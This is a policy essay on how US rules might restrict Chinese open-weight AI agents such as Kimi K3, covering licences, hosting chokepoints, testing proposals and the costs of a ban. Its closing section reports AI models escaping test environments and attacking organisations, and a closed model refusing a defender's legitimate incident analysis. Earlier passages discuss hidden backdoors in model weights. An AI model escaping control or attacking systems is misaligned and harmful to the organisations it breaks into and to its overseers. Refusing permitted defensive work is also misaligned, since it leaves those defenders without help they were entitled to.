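Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The 1.56-terabyte file fits on a portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a fast office connection (one gigabit per second). Nobody can recall these copies the way a carmaker can trace and recall its cars. Copies running offline send nothing to Moonshot, which makes them the least useful for spying and the hardest to enforce a general ban against.

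Kimi K3 is much harder to run than to copy, because its weights alone would fill the memory of about a dozen Nvidia H200 chips. *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that analysts think most companies would struggle to run the model themselves, so the big cloud companies are important to its spread. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers publish their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, the hosting companies are such a chokepoint. A rule aimed at them would cover most American users of Kimi K3 without searches of private computers, but it would do little about smaller Chinese models that run on an ordinary office machine.

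### What the rule would have to define

| Term | Possible definition | A case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered agent | Software that lets an AI model read an organisation's files or accounts, or act through its tools, over several steps | A chatbot that gains access to mailboxes in an update |
| Covered model | The weights, plus any code needed to load them | Kimi K3, which comes with Moonshot's own code |
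| Developer link | A foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct whoever trained the model, writes the agent software or runs the service | A Singapore company with engineers in Hangzhou |
| Derived product | Anything that contains the covered weights or began its training from them | Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 |
| Host | Anyone who receives the agent's text in readable form or decides who will | A routing service such as OpenRouter |

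The definition of a covered model has to include code because a download can contain code as well as the model's weights. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page enable an option that lets code from Moonshot's repository run on the user's machine. A user who doesn't fix the version may later load newer code, which gives Moonshot a way to update a model that seems to be entirely under local control. An institution can prevent this by keeping its own reviewed copy of the code.

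The developer link needs to apply separately to the model, the agent software and the hosting service. The vehicle rule's ban on Chinese-controlled carmakers applies wherever the parts come from (Mayer Brown, 2025). The equivalent for agents would be to cover Kimi Claw even when it is connected to an American model, which makes sense because Moonshot would still hold the customer's files and agent software.

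Derived products are the hardest to define. The vehicle rule treats a whole automated-driving program as Chinese if one module is Chinese. Similarly, a model that an American company trains further from Kimi's weights would also count as Chinese, because any hidden behaviour could survive the extra training.

A model trained only on another model's answers contains none of that model's weights, and treating the two as linked would lead to strange results. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right and answers counted as a link, Kimi K3 would be partly American. Moonshot denies the accusation, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable probably came out too late to have had any effect. A limit based on weights is easier to apply than the DeepSeek order's phrase "developed using",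 which might cover any code a model helped write. However, it would miss the habits a model can pick up from another's answers.

### The three arrangements under the rule

The Commerce Department would have to decide whether to prohibit an agent because of the origin of its weights alone, or only if a linked company can still read the data or change the product. Hosted agents would be treated the same under either test, but the choice would determine whether the rule prohibits almost all other agents.

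| Case | If the origin of the weights is enough | If only continuing access counts |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry's official uses Kimi Claw | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A contractor runs a DeepSeek model offline on its own server | Prohibited, though hard to detect | Allowed |
| An American assistant runs a DeepSeek model on an American host | Prohibited, if the vendor discloses the model | Allowed |
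| The same assistant buys access from DeepSeek in China | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An American model runs in agent software that a Chinese company updates | Prohibited, because of the software | Prohibited, unless the user controls the updates |

The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or one hosted in Europe. An origin test would prohibit both. An access test would allow the startup's model as long as the Chinese developer had no further role. It would also allow the European service if no Chinese company could log in, but the European host would have to show an American regulator who had access.

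The access test fits espionage better, but a model that passes it could still have a backdoor in its weights. For an agent that writes code for a weapons maker, a government might reasonably use the origin test, because a backdoor could cause damage without an outside connection. Most office work doesn't justify the same precaution.

The department may not be able to ban downloads under its current powers. According to Interconnected, a technology newsletter, Harrell thinks courts might treat a download as an exchange of information, which the 1977 law behind the ICTS programme exempts. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exemption. The department didn't face this problem with cars, because selling a car is plainly a transaction.

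### Exemptions for open-source and older software

Kimi K3 wouldn't qualify for the vehicle rule's open-source exemption, because Moonshot hasn't published the model's training data. The code that loads the model might qualify on its own, since anyone can read it.

Sidley's *U.S. Department of Commerce Finalizes Connected Vehicles Supply Chain Restrictions* (2025) describes the exemption for older software, which depends on who maintains the code after a cut-off date. This exemption fits downloaded weights better, because a weights file doesn't change after someone downloads it and an American company could adapt it without involving the developer. If a rule for agents had a cut-off of 1 January 2028, every Chinese model published before then could stay in use on those terms.

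But the reasons behind that exemption only partly apply to models. Flaws in a model's weights are hard to find, as they are in the old chips that the department refused to exempt. However, companies often replace a model within a year or two, while a chip design may stay in cars for decades, so a hidden flaw in a model would have less time to do harm.

A fixed cut-off would also help AI users less than carmakers, because old models fall behind quickly. A rolling exemption would be more useful. A model could qualify once its weights had been public for six months, an independent laboratory had tested them, and the user had removed any way for the developer to send code or updates. Six months would give researchers time to find ordinary weaknesses and perhaps a poorly hidden backdoor, although they could still miss a well-hidden one.

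### Kimi K3's licence

When an American cloud company hosts a Chinese model, the developer can't read the traffic, but it may have a contract with the host. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 generally lets anyone use, change and sell copies of the model. But a company that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The requirement also covers models built from Kimi K3, so a host can't avoid it by training the model further.

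Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that a year earlier Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name. Interconnected calls the new $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what the three companies earned from services based on Kimi K3. The talks were at an early stage in late August and might not have led to agreements.

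The licence doesn't give Moonshot access to customers' files. But Moonshot's separate agreements with hosts are private, so customers can't tell what else a host has promised. To collect a share of the revenue, Moonshot would need to know at least how much business each host did with Kimi K3. A badly drafted contract might also give Moonshot usage records or let its engineers log in to fix faults. Moonshot could refuse to renew an agreement, perhaps on Beijing's orders, and an American host would then have to withdraw the model or risk a lawsuit, even though the host's copy still worked. A rule could address most of these risks by making hosts disclose such contracts to the government and forbidding clauses that give the developer data or login access.

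A ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines doesn't need an agreement, because the licence exempts internal use. But if one of its employees uses the model through a large cloud provider, that access depends on a contract that the ministry may never see.

The licence still requires the name "Kimi K3" on products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, but it exempts anyone who gets the model through Moonshot or a "certified" host. A product like Composer 2 could therefore run on Kimi K3 through a certified host without naming it, which would make the relabelled model harder for buyers to recognise.

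Moonshot's attempt to earn money from the model through contracts has given the US government a clearer way to restrict it. Interconnected argues that the Commerce Department would find it much easier to describe a signed agreement with Moonshot as a transaction than to describe a free download as one. Sanctions on Moonshot would also make such an agreement illegal.

### Testing before restricting

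*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security, proposes a policy based on *Red Lines*, a June 2026 CNAS study by the same author. The government would test each Chinese model, publish the results and use them to write standards for all models. Cloud companies and business customers would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and government buyers would follow. The Commerce Department could then use the ICTS programme to stop American firms from hosting the worst models or sending requests to Chinese servers.

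It could do this as it did with Kaspersky, by naming a company such as Moonshot because of its ties to Chinese security services. Or it could write a rule for a whole class, as it did for cars, and use the test results to decide which models, developers and uses the rule covers. The second approach would be more flexible than the vehicle rule, under which a Chinese part can't avoid the ban by passing a test.

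The best argument for this approach is that businesses, allies and courts are more likely to accept restrictions backed by published evidence. The government can already produce some of that evidence quickly. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department withheld the results for months. CNAS wants the department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each release and the Energy Department to run a secret programme of attacks on Chinese models. The Just Security article estimates that regular testing at CAISI would cost $60 million a year.

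Hosting companies are a sensible first target, since they promise very little. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but its documentation now states that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves evaluation to customers.

The proposal relies too heavily on what tests can measure. It lists backdoors alongside hijacking as something testers can measure, but nobody knows how often existing scanners would find a backdoor that a state had designed. The article also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, although GLM-5.2 had done well in CAISI's hijacking tests in July. It also calls for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers" through export controls and sanctions. Beijing will dismiss test results from a government with that aim, and some American companies may too. Joint assessments with allies,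 which the article also recommends, would be more convincing.

### The same tests for American models

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing whether each sufficiently capable model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. A model from any country could enter the American market if it passed, and would have to leave if later tests found a serious flaw. China could hardly object in principle, since it makes companies submit their models for approval before offering them to the Chinese public.

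Equal treatment would catch dangerous American models that an origin test ignores, and it would be harder to use as disguised protectionism. But a hosted Chinese agent could pass all three proposed tests and still send a ministry's files to a company that must obey Chinese intelligence officers. The tests would need to be combined with a rule about who can read the data. Removing a flawed model from the market would work for a hosted service but not for copies already downloaded.

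The US government has chosen a weaker approach than either proposal. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's testing arrangement relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily before release and doesn't restrict open models afterwards. Officials were separately negotiating limits on Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to a general ban.

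### Different remedies for different risks

A single ban applies the same remedy to an agent that leaks files and an agent that could cut off a city's power. *A new risk framework for Chinese technology products and investments* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, instead asks officials to identify the specific risk, weigh it against the product's benefits and choose the narrowest remedy that works. Under the proposal, the National Security Council, which advises the president, would oversee the process, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would prepare the assessments.

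This approach might produce different rules for agents doing different kinds of work. A company worried about data could use a Chinese model as long as an American host ran it and an auditor checked where the data went. An electricity operator could use such a model to summarise manuals but not to control equipment. A limit on how much work an institution gives to one supplier would reduce the harm if that supplier withdrew its service.

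The drone ban shows what happens without such a process. The Chinese company DJI has 70% to 90% of the American market, and Brookings found few good, affordable alternatives. The Federal Communications Commission gave only a brief public explanation when it barred new imports, and the ban disrupted the work of construction firms, utilities and emergency services.

The proposal has two weaknesses when applied to agents. First, several departments would have to agree on each assessment, while a developer can release a new model every few months. Officials could avoid this by setting rules for types of use, which change less often than models. Second, Brookings counts lost jobs and weaker domestic industry among the risks. Those may be good reasons for a tariff, but mixing them with espionage makes security decisions look like trade policy. An earlier CNAS commentary, *America Needs Clear Standards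 for China Tech Decoupling* (2024), recommended limiting principles for much the same reason.

### The case for keeping open models available

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter on 24 July 2026 asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), doesn't mention China. It argues that open weights give small companies cheap access to AI, create competition and let customers keep control of their data. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

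The Next Web reported on a separate letter in which nearly 200 startups addressed Chinese models directly and asked the administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. The signatories said a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept using the same models.

The argument about control is the most relevant to a sensitive institution. A ministry that runs a model itself can keep its files in-house, stay on a fixed version and keep working if the developer's government turns hostile. That applies as much to a Chinese ministry using an American open model as to an American agency using a Chinese one. The claim that many outside researchers will find a model's flaws is weaker. It's convincing for hijacking, which anyone can test for, but much less so for backdoors, since even researchers with the weights may not know what to look for.

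Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposes a ban on open models, calling it protectionist and ineffective. But he rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He would rather restrict chip exports, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and test open and closed models alike. The disagreement about attackers is about what criminals might do with a published model, which is a separate question from whether its user can trust it.

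### Commercial interests on both sides

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, so it gains when more companies run their own. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised the letter. Microsoft sells access to open models through its cloud service. Amazon and Google have similar businesses, and both joined the letter, which eventually had 235 signatories. About a month after it appeared, all three companies were discussing revenue from Kimi K3 with Moonshot. Startups want cheap models, and their investors want the startups to survive. The Atlantic Council's article against a ban comes from the general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

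Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest, since Kimi K3 competes with them at a much lower price. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but OpenAI did, even though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued for government guidance that would make Chinese models riskier to use, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank.

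These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't settle who is right. CrowdStrike, for example, signed the letter even though supporters of restrictions cite its own research on DeepSeek's code as evidence.

### What a ban would cost

At the average prices in the Menlo survey, an organisation that gave ten thousand briefing-sized tasks a day to closed models would pay about $3.6 million a year more than it would for open ones. If a serious compromise would cost it $500 million, the extra spending would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the yearly chance of one by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A weapons maker might reasonably expect that large a reduction from avoiding a hosted Chinese agent, but a food delivery company probably wouldn't expect it from avoiding an offline model that sorts restaurant menus. The cost would be lower if a good American open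 model could do the same work, and higher for a startup whose product depends on a particular Chinese one. Suhail Doshi, who runs the startup Particle, told reporters that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies, but a founder who uses these models has reason to exaggerate.

DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider. A general ban would therefore mostly stop it from using Chinese models for routine tasks, where the security gain is smallest. Bresnick, an analyst whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, worries more about startups with little money that connect sensitive data to foreign models without much scrutiny. A rule about hosting and data would protect their customers better than a promise not to use Chinese weights.

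Companies would also try to evade a ban by relabelling models. A vendor can rename a downloaded model, train it a little further and sell it as its own. An inspector who obtained the file could often detect this by comparing its weights with the original's, but most customers see only the model's answers. Carmakers keep records of their physical parts, but a regulator would need to make AI vendors declare which models they built on, and to protect employees who report false declarations. These declarations would mainly burden honest vendors, since dishonest ones might expect never to be inspected.

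Retaliation is another risk. In 2024 CNAS put American exports to China at $154 billion and warned that vague powers to ban Chinese technology gave Beijing a pretext for arbitrary restrictions of its own. China has already told companies to stop using some American security software. A narrow rule with published reasons would give other countries less reason to join in, though it wouldn't prevent retaliation.

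A ban could also take away a tool that defenders need. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. The company then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The incident shows that defenders need to have a capable model on their own machines before an attack. An American open-weight model might have worked as well, but a ban would leave defenders with fewer choices.

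The attacker in that case was American, so an origin test would not have flagged it. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Each company found out only days or weeks later. An institution that replaces a Chinese agent with an American one therefore still needs limited permissions, blocked connections and someone to read the logs.
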